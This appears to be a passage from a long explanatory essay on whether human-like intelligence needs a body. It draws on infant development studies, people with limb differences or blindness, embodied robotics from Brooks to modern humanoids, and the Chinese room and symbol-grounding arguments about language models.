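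Babies who crawl also tend to be better at searching for hidden objects. In a common test, an experimenter hides a toy in one place and then in another while a baby watches, and many babies keep looking in the first place. Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos tested babies aged eight and a half months. With a three-second delay, 76% of those who had been crawling or using a wheeled walker for at least nine weeks looked in the right place, compared with 13% of those who could not yet get around. Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than babies who didn't crawl at all, perhaps because dragging themselves along took all their attention.

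Campos and colleagues also followed seven infants with spina bifida, a condition that often delays crawling. The infants found a hidden toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards. They started crawling between 8.5 and 13.5 months, which makes age alone a less likely explanation. Still, Anderson and colleagues say nobody had yet shown that crawling causes the improvement, because the motorised-cart experiments hadn't been done for this skill.

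### Sticky mittens

Babies start reaching before they crawl, so Amy Needham and colleagues looked for a way to give them early experience of reaching. They gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens and light toys that stuck to the mittens, so even a clumsy swat could pick up a toy. After practicing ten minutes a day for two weeks, the babies reached for toys seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for babies without training.

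van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, examined the 17 studies that followed and found the evidence for better reaching weak. In one much-cited study, the time that trained babies spent reaching and grasping rose from 12% to 30%, while for babies who only watched a parent move the toys it rose from 5% to 12%. The trained group had started at more than twice the level of the other group. Later papers reused the same babies for comparison, so the literature contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

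A larger test followed in Sweden. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, fixed their main measures before collecting data. Libertus had also run some of the earlier studies with positive results. The team randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds, 32 per group, to use the mittens, watch a parent move the toys, or have no training. Over the two weeks, the average number of trials on which babies reached for a toy rose from 2.5 to 4.0 out of eight, but training made no difference to the increase. Sensors on the thumb and index finger also showed no advantage from training in how the babies moved or prepared to grasp. Parents logged an average of about 90 minutes of mittens training, of a planned 140 or so, but the result was the same when the team counted only the trained babies who had completed at least an hour.

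Studies of how babies understand other people's actions have been more consistent. In the standard test, a baby watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the experimenter swaps the toys, the hand reaches for either the old toy in its new place or the new toy in the old place. A baby who looks longer when the hand goes for the new toy has apparently noticed which toy the person wanted. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues found this in three-month-olds after 200 seconds with the mittens, but not in babies who hadn't used them yet. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent samples with effects on social perception. The effect can be narrow, though, and in one study it disappeared when the test used different toys from the training.

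The original idea was that practice improves a baby's reaching and that better reaching helps it understand how others reach. If the Swedish result is right, practice doesn't improve the baby's reaching. Perhaps finding that a toy comes along when it moves its hand is enough to help a baby understand how others reach.

### People born without arms

Some theories of embodied concepts have a counterpart in research on action recognition. This counterpart theory holds that when you see someone play a guitar, your brain covertly imitates the movements, and this is how you know what the person is doing. If so, someone born without arms should find the action difficult to recognise, because they cannot make those movements themselves.

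In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested action recognition in eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms and 27 people with typical arms. Everyone watched clips of an actress miming 20 actions, starting with a third of a second of each and continuing in up to 14 steps until they could name it. The people without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps, compared with 4.7 for the others. The data favoured, by a factor of about six, the hypothesis that the first group was at least as good at the task as the second.

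Vannuscorps and Caramazza then reduced the picture to twelve dots of light that moved with the actor's joints. On arm actions, the seven participants who had legs had a median score of 10 out of 20, compared with 14 for the comparison group. On actions that didn't depend on the arms, the medians were 18 and 17. The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video. So experience of making a movement seems to help people recognise it when there is little to see, but seems unnecessary when the view is good.

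The same researchers had first tested five of these people, two of whom did well with the dots, and concluded that vision was enough even with very poor images. They changed their minds after testing three more people and doing a new analysis. The group is also more varied than the phrase "born without upper limbs" suggests. Four of the eight had no hands, but one had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and the others had partial hands or a few fingers. Some of them must have had a good deal of experience handling things.

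In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether a picture showed a left or a right hand. People born with only one hand made more errors than people with two, and also did worse than people who had lost a hand later. The comparison with amputees is useful because both groups now have one hand, but only the amputees grew up with two. This looks like a real effect of early bodily experience, but on a fairly narrow task.

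### What blind adults know about colour and appearance

Blind adults know a lot about colour, although John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought that a person blind from birth could have no idea of it. Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar words were in meaning, including visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". The two groups gave almost the same answers, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman had earlier found that blind children use colour words and the words "look" and "see" appropriately.

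Their knowledge has gaps, however. Bedny's group also compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look, and found broad similarities with some clear differences. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives the example that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. They knew the colours without treating them as important, which is reasonable for people who never use colour to tell whether a tomato is ripe.

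How much blind and sighted people agree about colour also depends on the kind of object. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that they agree more about natural things, such as bananas, and artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about other artefacts. One possible reason is that blind people infer some of what they know about colour. A person who understands what a stop sign is for can infer that all stop signs should have the same conspicuous colour, but no one can infer a mug's colour from its other properties. People may also talk more about the colours of bananas and stop signs.

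### Children with severe early motor impairment

Babies with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 are a stricter test of the role of movement. The disease destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles. It usually appears within six months of birth, and without treatment these children never sit unaided. Their intelligence is usually unaffected, according to *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of research that measures early vocabulary. The review cites an Italian study in which 81% of these babies had preserved comprehension at eight months.

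That figure is encouraging but weak evidence about the body. Many healthy babies have only just begun to crawl at eight months, so a baby who can't crawl hasn't missed much by then. The research on older children is thin. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, searched thirty years of publications on the disease and cognition and found only nine studies that met their criteria. Some children with the disease do have cognitive impairments. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two of them, though it notes that earlier reports often described such children as unusually bright. Two cases can't show whether the lack of movement caused the impairments.

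Children with cerebral palsy often have much more difficulty with language than other children. In one study of patients aged 2 to 18, 35.7% understood no communication. But cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, which can also impair language directly, so these children's difficulties are not good evidence that a mind needs movement.

Limited movement seems to affect people's ability to find their way around most. In a small study that Anderson and colleagues describe, nine young adults with spina bifida took longer than nine able-bodied people to learn a route by car, noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. To find out what kind of experience helps, Nigel Foreman and colleagues let children aged four to six get to know a room containing objects, and later asked them to find the objects. Some children walked freely and some walked where an adult led them. Others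 sat in a wheelchair, and either told the adult where to go or had no say. The children who chose the route did best, whether they walked or rode, so control over the journey mattered more than walking, as it did for the babies in the motorised cart.

### Other senses, language or innate structure

These people's abilities could come from the senses and movements they do have, from what others told them, or from innate structure that needs little experience. The explanation differs from one ability to another.

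Other senses best explain how people without arms recognise actions, since they spend their lives watching other people's hands. Language could teach them the name of an action, but could hardly teach them to recognise it from about a second of silent video. An innate ability to perceive human movement may help, though nobody is born knowing what playing the guitar looks like. Other senses probably also explain how people with facial paralysis recognise expressions. Some people born with the condition do so as well as anyone, which shows that vision can be enough, although *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* notes that they may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate.

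Colour is different because only sight detects it. Neither touch nor an innate idea of colour can tell a blind person that bananas are yellow, so this knowledge must come from language and from reasoning about what people say. Blind and sighted people differ on whether a bear is bigger than a cow, which people rarely mention, and this supports the explanation. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who have been blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. We would expect this if language conveys part of the association and sight adds the rest.

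The case for innate structure is weaker here. Some people born without a limb feel a phantom one, which suggests that the brain comes with a map of a complete body. But *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* (Reilly and Sirigu, 2011) notes that the great majority do not, and none of Vannuscorps and Caramazza's eight participants reported any phantom sensations. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children aged 8 to 17 who gained sight through treatment after having had almost none. They could tell objects apart by looking but couldn't match them to objects they knew by touch. If people are born with a link between sight and touch, it did not survive these children's years of near-blindness. The findings on the babies with muscular atrophy don't separate the three explanations, since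 these babies can see and hear, and people talk to them.

### Why none of these is a mind without a body

Every subject in these studies has a body. The people without arms feel pressure, heat and hunger, and most of them walk. Blind people handle objects and move through rooms. A baby with muscular atrophy sees, hears, and feels someone pick it up and feed it. Even the kittens in the gondola walked around in the dark for the rest of the day.

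Each study therefore shows what a mind can do when it lacks one part of bodily experience but has the rest. It doesn't show that a mind could do without all of it. A person can live without either one of their kidneys, but not without both. Blind people also learn about colour from people who can see, so their knowledge still depends partly on other people's sight.

These findings count against any claim that a particular body part is necessary, for example that nobody can understand what hands do without having had hands. They can't refute the more general claim that some body is necessary and almost any will do.

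## Robots built to test the idea

Engineers can start with a machine that has neither a body nor a mind and give it the body first, whereas psychologists can't take away a person's body to see what remains of the mind. Some roboticists began with the body in the 1980s because they thought artificial intelligence research had started with the wrong problems. They expected reasoning to come fairly easily once a machine could move around and perceive things.

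### Moravec's paradox

Computers of the 1980s could play a strong game of draughts, while robots had trouble crossing a cluttered room. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Most people expected the reverse, so the observation became known as Moravec's paradox. In an example from the research organisation Epoch AI, people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

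Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, so we do both very well and without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and evolution has had little time to make it efficient. We are bad at it, which is why we find it hard and why a machine doesn't need to be very good to beat us.

Epoch AI thinks this explanation captures something important but doesn't accept it as it stands. One problem is that old abilities aren't always hard to copy. Hearts, for example, are ancient, but engineers can easily build a pump.

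The paradox also gives some reason to doubt that intelligence requires a body. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec compares calculation to little ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which can form only when the water is calm. He says it is much easier to make the ripples in a shallow pan instead. If he is right, at least one kind of thinking doesn't need the older machinery that underlies it in people. Moravec also believed that human reasoning works only because this machinery supports it, but a calculator works without it.

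### Brooks's layers of behaviour

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. The system needs sensors and motors, and typed input is not enough. This is a version of the requirement claim, and Brooks meant it as a guide to building robots. Elephants are intelligent even though they don't play chess, so he thought researchers should try to match the abilities people share with other animals before attempting the ones only people have.

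Most mobile robots of the time worked in stages. A vision program described the room as a list of objects and their positions, a planner used the description to choose a route, and the motors followed it. Brooks thought the description was the weak point. In a standard puzzle, a program has to work out how a monkey can reach some bananas, and the programmer describes only the boxes, the bananas and what is above what. A program can't use that description to decide whether the bananas are rotten. By choosing what to include, the programmer has already done much of the work that requires intelligence. Brooks argued instead that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. A robot then only has to sense the right things often enough.

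In his design, the subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensing to action. The bottom layer can run the robot alone. Engineers then add a layer that can block or replace some of the signals in the layer below, which otherwise keeps working as before.

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers and found its way by sonar. The bottom layer treated each echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left and another two metres to the right would produce pushes of 1 and ¼, for a net push of ¾ to the right. When the net push was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried away when someone approached.

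The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random direction and added it to the push from the obstacles. The sum replaced the bottom layer's command, so Allen set off somewhere new but still veered away from walls, and the stopping reflex worked as before. The third layer looked for distant places and headed toward them. Avoiding obstacles kept taking Allen off course, so this layer also measured how far and in what direction the robot had travelled, and corrected the heading. Allen had no map and no planned route, though someone watching would think it had decided to cross the room and was picking its way around the furniture.

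The robots needed very little computing power. Brooks describes two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, whose three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove the car toward anything that moved, and another stopped it when something was too close. Together they made the car follow people at a short distance, although neither layer contained an instruction to do that.

A more ambitious robot, Herbert, had 24 small processors and an arm for collecting drink cans. It was unreliable, and a critic wrote in 1998 that there was no record of it ever fetching a can without a fault. Other engineers found that the upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change to one behaviour could mean redesigning the whole controller. This was a serious problem because the layers were supposed to let a robot grow more capable gradually.

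Brooks also had an evolutionary reason to expect the approach to lead to human intelligence. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and nearly three billion years passed before the first fish. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be rather simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. But the time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build, because evolution doesn't work toward a goal. And even if reasoning is simple for a creature that can already move and sense, that doesn't show it is impossible for anything else.

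### Kirsh's objection: things that are absent

Brooks went further in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation". He wanted to remove explicit representations from his robots and stop testing them in specially prepared environments, according to a historical study of the essay (Jordanous, 2020). His approach is an engineering version of the replacement thesis, which tries to explain thinking without symbols and inference.

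Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that the approach works only when the situation contains enough clues to settle what to do next. He accepted that this covers more tasks than one might expect. For example, a person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a corner of the right shape and try a piece to see whether it fits. The puzzle is visually demanding but intellectually simple, because a correct placement never causes trouble later and so the person doesn't need to think ahead.

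Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires the host to put out enough cups and biscuits for people who may not have arrived yet, and to arrange everything on a tray so that it doesn't topple on the way to the parlour. After that, something like Brooks's layers might manage the pouring and stirring. Kirsh says the same difficulty arises when someone has to predict what others will do, prepare for a distant event, follow advice, solve a problem or make something new. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident, you expect to see him on crutches and can recognise him from a distance, even though nothing you could see beforehand would have led you to expect the crutches.

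According to Kirsh, Brooks claimed that about 97% of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh thinks people use concepts much more often than that. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 3% could include most of what we want from a general intelligence. Kirsh accepts that robots like Allen have internal states that carry information, since the signals in their wires vary with things in the world. If that is enough to count as representation, he says, Brooks's robots have representations. But they can't take a property they have detected in one thing, such as the red of an apple, and consider whether something else, such as paint, could have it.

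Brooks anticipated part of the objection when he considered the view that symbols were evolution's key invention, and that AI researchers could therefore start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He answered that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This was a reasonable point about robots in 1990, but it doesn't explain how a grounded robot would come to plan a tea party.

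Lynn Andrea Stein and Andy Clark offer better replies. Stein, also at MIT, extended one of the laboratory's robots so that it could follow directions to a place it had never visited. The robot first ran through the journey with imagined sensor readings, using the same machinery as for real ones. This is close to Barsalou's theory that people think about absent things by partly re-enacting perception. Clark suggests that people often deal with absent things by putting something present in their place, such as a sketch, a scale model or words. With a scale model, for example, an architect can use ordinary looking and moving to think about a house that hasn't been built.

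Both replies show how a mind that evolved for acting could think about things that are not in front of it. Kirsh's main point still holds, though, because an imagined sensor reading and a sketch of a house are both representations. Thinking about an absent thing may use the mechanisms for perceiving and acting, but it still requires something that stands for that thing.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni questions whether AI researchers need robots. He accepts Brooks's aim of building complete agents that cope with a real environment, but argues that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Software agents are also cheaper to build and easier to experiment with than robots. Ma and Narayanan's web agent, which earns money by selling code fixes, is a later version of the same idea.

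### Cog

In the early 1990s Brooks, who had been building insect-like robots, set out with Stein and others at MIT to build Cog, a humanoid robot that would learn as a child does. They hypothesized that human-level intelligence requires long experience of interacting with people, as infants have. They gave Cog a human shape partly because they thought people would treat it more like a person and so teach it more. They also suspected that even abilities such as understanding language might come more easily to something that perceives the world as we do.

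Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. Its camera eyes could jump quickly from one thing to another, as ours do, and saw more detail at the centre of the view. Its builders planned for it to learn first how its own movements changed what it sensed, then to follow people's attention and imitate them. People who found its behaviour appropriate would teach it more, much as parents respond to a baby that has begun to babble.

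Some of the early steps worked. Cog learned to reach toward things it saw by comparing where its hand ended up with where it was looking. It could turn a crank and play a drum, and it could find faces and follow them with its eyes. In one late experiment it poked at objects with its arm and used their sudden movement to work out where an object ended and the table began. But it didn't learn to talk, and its separate skills never combined into anything like the mind of a small child.

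All development of Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot is now in the MIT Museum. The group had moved on to other robots, including a successor called Coco. It isn't clear exactly why the project ended, but it didn't end because a result had settled the hypothesis. The goals had included hands, hearing, touch and a voice, but nobody ever gave Cog years of company and teaching comparable to a childhood.

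Even a finished Cog would have been a weak test of whether human-like intelligence requires a body and slow experience of the physical world. If it had developed into something like a person, it would have shown that a body and a social upbringing are enough, but not that they are necessary. Its failure to do so is hard to interpret because the learning methods of the 1990s also worked poorly on text and images. A fair test would give the same powerful learning method to one system with a body and one without. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the body was a distraction and that Cog should have been a software simulation.

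### Bodies that do part of the work

The strongest results in this tradition came from machines with no electronics. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built mechanical legs that walked down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, at a rate set by its length and how its weight is distributed. The walker regulates its speed without measuring it. It loses energy whenever a foot hits the ground and gets it back by moving downhill. If it goes slightly too fast, it hits the ground harder and loses more energy than the slope returns, so it slows down. It speeds up when it goes slightly too slowly, because it then loses less energy than the slope returns.

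In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina, Russ Tedrake and Martijn Wisse described three robots, built at Cornell, Delft and MIT, that did this on level ground. They used small amounts of power in place of the slope. Engineers compare the efficiency of walkers by dividing the energy used by the weight moved and the distance covered:

cost of transport = energy / (weight × distance)

The Cornell robot used about 0.2 joules of energy to move each newton of its weight one metre, roughly the same as a person. Honda's ASIMO, the best-known humanoid of the time, used an estimated 3.2 joules, sixteen times as much. Counting only mechanical work, the figures were about 0.055 for the Cornell robot, 0.05 for a person and 1.6 for ASIMO. ASIMO used its motors to control its joints throughout each step, whereas the Cornell robot mostly let its legs swing. But the Cornell robot could only walk forward, while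 ASIMO could turn, stop and climb stairs.

Humanoid robots still face this trade-off. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks wrote that people walk with springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next, while humanoid robots are stiff and use powerful motors to balance. When such a robot falls, its fast-moving legs can injure someone. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and, by Brooks's estimate, needs at least eight times the energy, so a full-sized robot can be dangerous even if a small one seems harmless. He advises people to stay three metres away from a walking full-sized humanoid.

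Rolf Pfeifer, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Zurich, and Josh Bongard generalize from cases like these in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006). They argue that a body's shape and materials can do work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. A hard metal gripper needs precise instructions to hold an egg, but soft fingertips fit themselves around the egg without anyone calculating its shape. Moving also improves the information a robot receives. When it turns an object in its hand, what it sees and feels changes together, which makes the object easier to learn about.

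Pfeifer was right that designers should consider the body and the controller together, since a well-designed body makes control simpler. But software can sometimes take over a job from the body. Early versions of Digit, a walking robot made by Agility Robotics, stored energy in fibreglass springs. In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for the company says that motors and software can now imitate the springs. Pfeifer's examples therefore show that bodies are useful for control, but not that software could never do the same job.

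### The dispute over touch

Most of Brooks's 2025 essay is about hands. He describes how the robot companies Figure and Tesla planned to teach their humanoids manual skills from video of people at work. They reasoned that learning from large amounts of data had already worked for speech, images and text, so it should work for dexterity too. Brooks thinks they misunderstand those successes and are collecting the wrong data.

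In all three cases, he argues, engineers had first put the data into a form that suited the task. Before training a speech program, for example, they usually cut the microphone signal into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using techniques that owe much to the telephone industry's work on what a listener needs to hear. People have long been able to record sounds and pictures and play them back to someone else, but nobody can yet do this for touch, so there is no comparable store of recordings and no agreed way of preparing the data.

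Such a recording would have to include a great deal of data. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip, so the person can grip harder before dropping it. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, but she had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt to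 the numbness. Like the animals and people in the developmental studies, she lacked one part of bodily experience and kept the rest.

One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she handles things very differently from other people and couldn't do many manual jobs at the usual speed. He added that people can reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the one they want. This is a better example than the match, because more video won't help when a camera can't see the object. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks did not object, since he claimed only that ordinary cameras are not enough.

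One reader objected that robots might become dexterous from enough video, just as language models became fluent from text alone, which many people had thought impossible because words refer to things outside the text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model trains on text and produces text, whereas a robot trained on video has to produce forces that the video doesn't record. Video does contain some clues about force, such as how far a sponge squashes when someone squeezes it. Experiments with the robot foundation models of 2026, large networks trained on many physical tasks, are beginning to test whether these clues are enough. A robot that could find the right object inside a closed bag using only ordinary cameras would refute Brooks, but one that succeeded with touch sensors would support him.

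Experts also disagree about how long this will take. Scientific American contrasts Brooks's forecast with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved, while Brooks said that September that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's company builds warehouse robots with wheels instead of legs.

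### From physical skill to general intelligence

These robots support a good deal of what Brooks and Pfeifer said about physical skill. A robot doesn't need a map to get around a room where things move, if it senses the right things often enough, and well-designed legs can greatly reduce the energy it needs to walk. Consistent with Moravec's observation, robots still have difficulty handling ordinary objects more than sixty years after the first computer-controlled hand stacked blocks.

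The evidence for the larger claim is much weaker. Brooks expected reasoning and language to come easily to machines that had first learned to move and perceive, but no robot in this tradition got that far. Language models then acquired much of both without learning to move. Brooks acknowledges his surprise that they became fluent without the grounding in experience that researchers had expected them to need, though he adds that they still have a strong tendency to make things up. Supporters of the physical grounding hypothesis can answer that producing fluent text is not the same as understanding it, but the claim then depends on whether language models understand what they write rather than on what robots can do.

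## Whether words can have meaning for a machine without a body

A language model's sentences mean something to the people who read them. Whether they mean anything to the model is another matter, and the best-known philosophical argument for a body concludes that they can't. The argument has three premises:

1. Symbols have no meaning if the only things that define them are other symbols.
2. Understanding requires meaning.
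3. Only sensing and acting can give symbols their meaning.

These three premises imply that a machine that has never sensed or acted understands nothing, however well it writes. To conclude that human-like general intelligence requires a body, one must also assume that such intelligence requires understanding and that the sensing and acting must happen through a physical body. Someone could accept all three premises and still reject either assumption.

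### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

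Some critics answered that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, an argument known as the robot reply. Searle answered that by adding a causal connection to the world, these critics had already conceded his main point that handling symbols isn't enough. He also thought the addition wouldn't produce understanding. If his room were inside the robot's head, some of the characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he passed out would make the arms move, but he wouldn't know this. He wouldn't see what was in front of the camera or feel the arms move, and he would follow the same kind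 of rules as before.

Searle's Chinese room argument therefore gives little support to the view that AI needs a body. If he is right, a robot controlled by a program understands no more than a chatbot does. He thought both lack whatever it is about brains that causes understanding, and a robot body doesn't supply it. Anyone who uses the Chinese room to argue that AI needs a body has to accept his conclusion about the room while rejecting his conclusion about robots.

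In the story, the room's answers are also as good as a native speaker's, so the story doesn't show that a machine without understanding would fail at anything. The room could be highly intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence by the goals an agent can achieve.

### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad roughly agreed with Searle about the room but not about the robot. In 1990 he described what he called the symbol grounding problem. In his main example, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more unknown words. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because the learner can keep looking up words for ever without finding out what any of them refers to.

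His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. The system would first store traces of the shapes that objects project onto its sensors. It would then pick out the features that, for example, all horses share and that distinguish them from other things. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at this. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses in this way, the system can learn other words through language. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise the first zebra it meets.

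Few words need a direct connection to the things they refer to. Harnad (2023), in the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, cites his group's work on dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest. But he insists that the learner must get those 1,000 some other way than through words. A language model that was also a robot "would have a shot at it" if it could recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to about as well as a person can, but a model with only text would not, however large it became. He admits that it is unclear how many senses are needed, or what kind of body.

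Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to a stored image only links one internal state to another, and that something must also make the image an image of horses. This is a fair criticism of the version of grounding that relies on stored traces. It is less effective against Harnad's 2023 post, where he describes grounding as the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to.

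### The octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models are in a similar position, even though they don't look words up in a dictionary. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself.

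Bender and Koller thought the castaways would eventually expose the octopus, for example when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. In their own version of the story, the castaways may never notice the change. Even then, the intuition remains that the octopus's messages mean something to the castaways but not to the octopus.

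The original thought experiment therefore combined a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction has held up poorly. Ma and Narayanan cite a 2025 experiment in which language models passed Turing's conversation test. Bender and Koller had said only that such a system would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, so they can reply that this one wasn't sensitive enough, but that reply gets weaker with each test the models pass. The claim about meaning could hold even if the octopus passed, but it applies to language models only to the extent that they resemble the octopus. One large difference is that the octopus overhears two people chatting, while a language model trains on hundreds of billions of words, many of them written to explain things that their readers had never seen.

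### Meaning from a word's role

One reply to the dictionary and octopus arguments is that relations between words can sometimes be enough for meaning. The clearest case is "and", because someone who knows that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true knows what "and" means, even though there is nothing in the world to point at. Some philosophers extend this to all words and hold that a word's meaning consists of the inferences it allows. Part of knowing what "larger" means is knowing that if a bucket is larger than a jug and the jug is larger than a cup, the bucket is larger than the cup.

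Language models are well suited to learning such relations. A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called a vector. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each prediction so that the correct word becomes more likely. Words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

For most words, though, this leaves out what connects them to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of words are consistent, and that nothing inside a network determines whether it fits our world. A long fantasy novel can be consistent and still describe no real place. Researchers have found that the vectors for some groups of words, such as colours, are arranged much like the things they name, but a matching arrangement isn't enough either. The letters of the alphabet have an order, as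 do the houses in a street, but that doesn't make the letter A refer to the first house.

The premise that symbols can't get meaning from other symbols is false for "and" and probably for much of logic and mathematics, but it is much more plausible for "horse". According to *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill offer a word's role as a kind of meaning that a model could have without its words referring to anything, and don't claim that role gives a word reference.

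### Reference borrowed from other people

A different reply accepts that "horse" needs a connection to horses but denies that each speaker must make it personally. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such chains. Chalmers similarly argues that a system that has read enough about Barack Obama can think about him, much as people who know him only from newspapers do.

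A correspondent compared language models to blind people, who learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad answered that blind people connect what they hear to their own direct experience. People who talk about uranium can do the same, since they have handled rocks and metals. In Harnad's view, people can borrow the meanings of some words only because they have already learned the meanings of others from their own experience.

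This answer conflates what a word refers to with what it means to the speaker. If nobody had ever seen a horse, "horse" couldn't refer to horses, so someone in the community must have a direct connection to them. But not everyone needs one, and a speaker can borrow the reference of every word they use without circularity, as long as others in the community have the direct connections. Harnad is also asking what a word means *to* the speaker, and borrowed reference may not be enough for that. Someone can repeat a remark about quarks, and the remark is about quarks even if they have no idea what it means.

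### Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions

Even reference requires more than a causal chain. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't represent anything, and it can't be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require a history that gives the internal state a function. For example, evolution selected some cells in the visual part of the brain for responding to edges, so it is an error when one of them responds and there is no edge. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.

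Text provides language models with the required information because people who live in the world wrote it. The required history is harder to find, because success at predicting the next word depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it in a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second program learns to predict the rankings, and engineers then train the model to score well with it. An answer can now fail because it is false, not only because it is unlikely text. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A network trained only on moves from the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, apparently because this helped it predict the next move.

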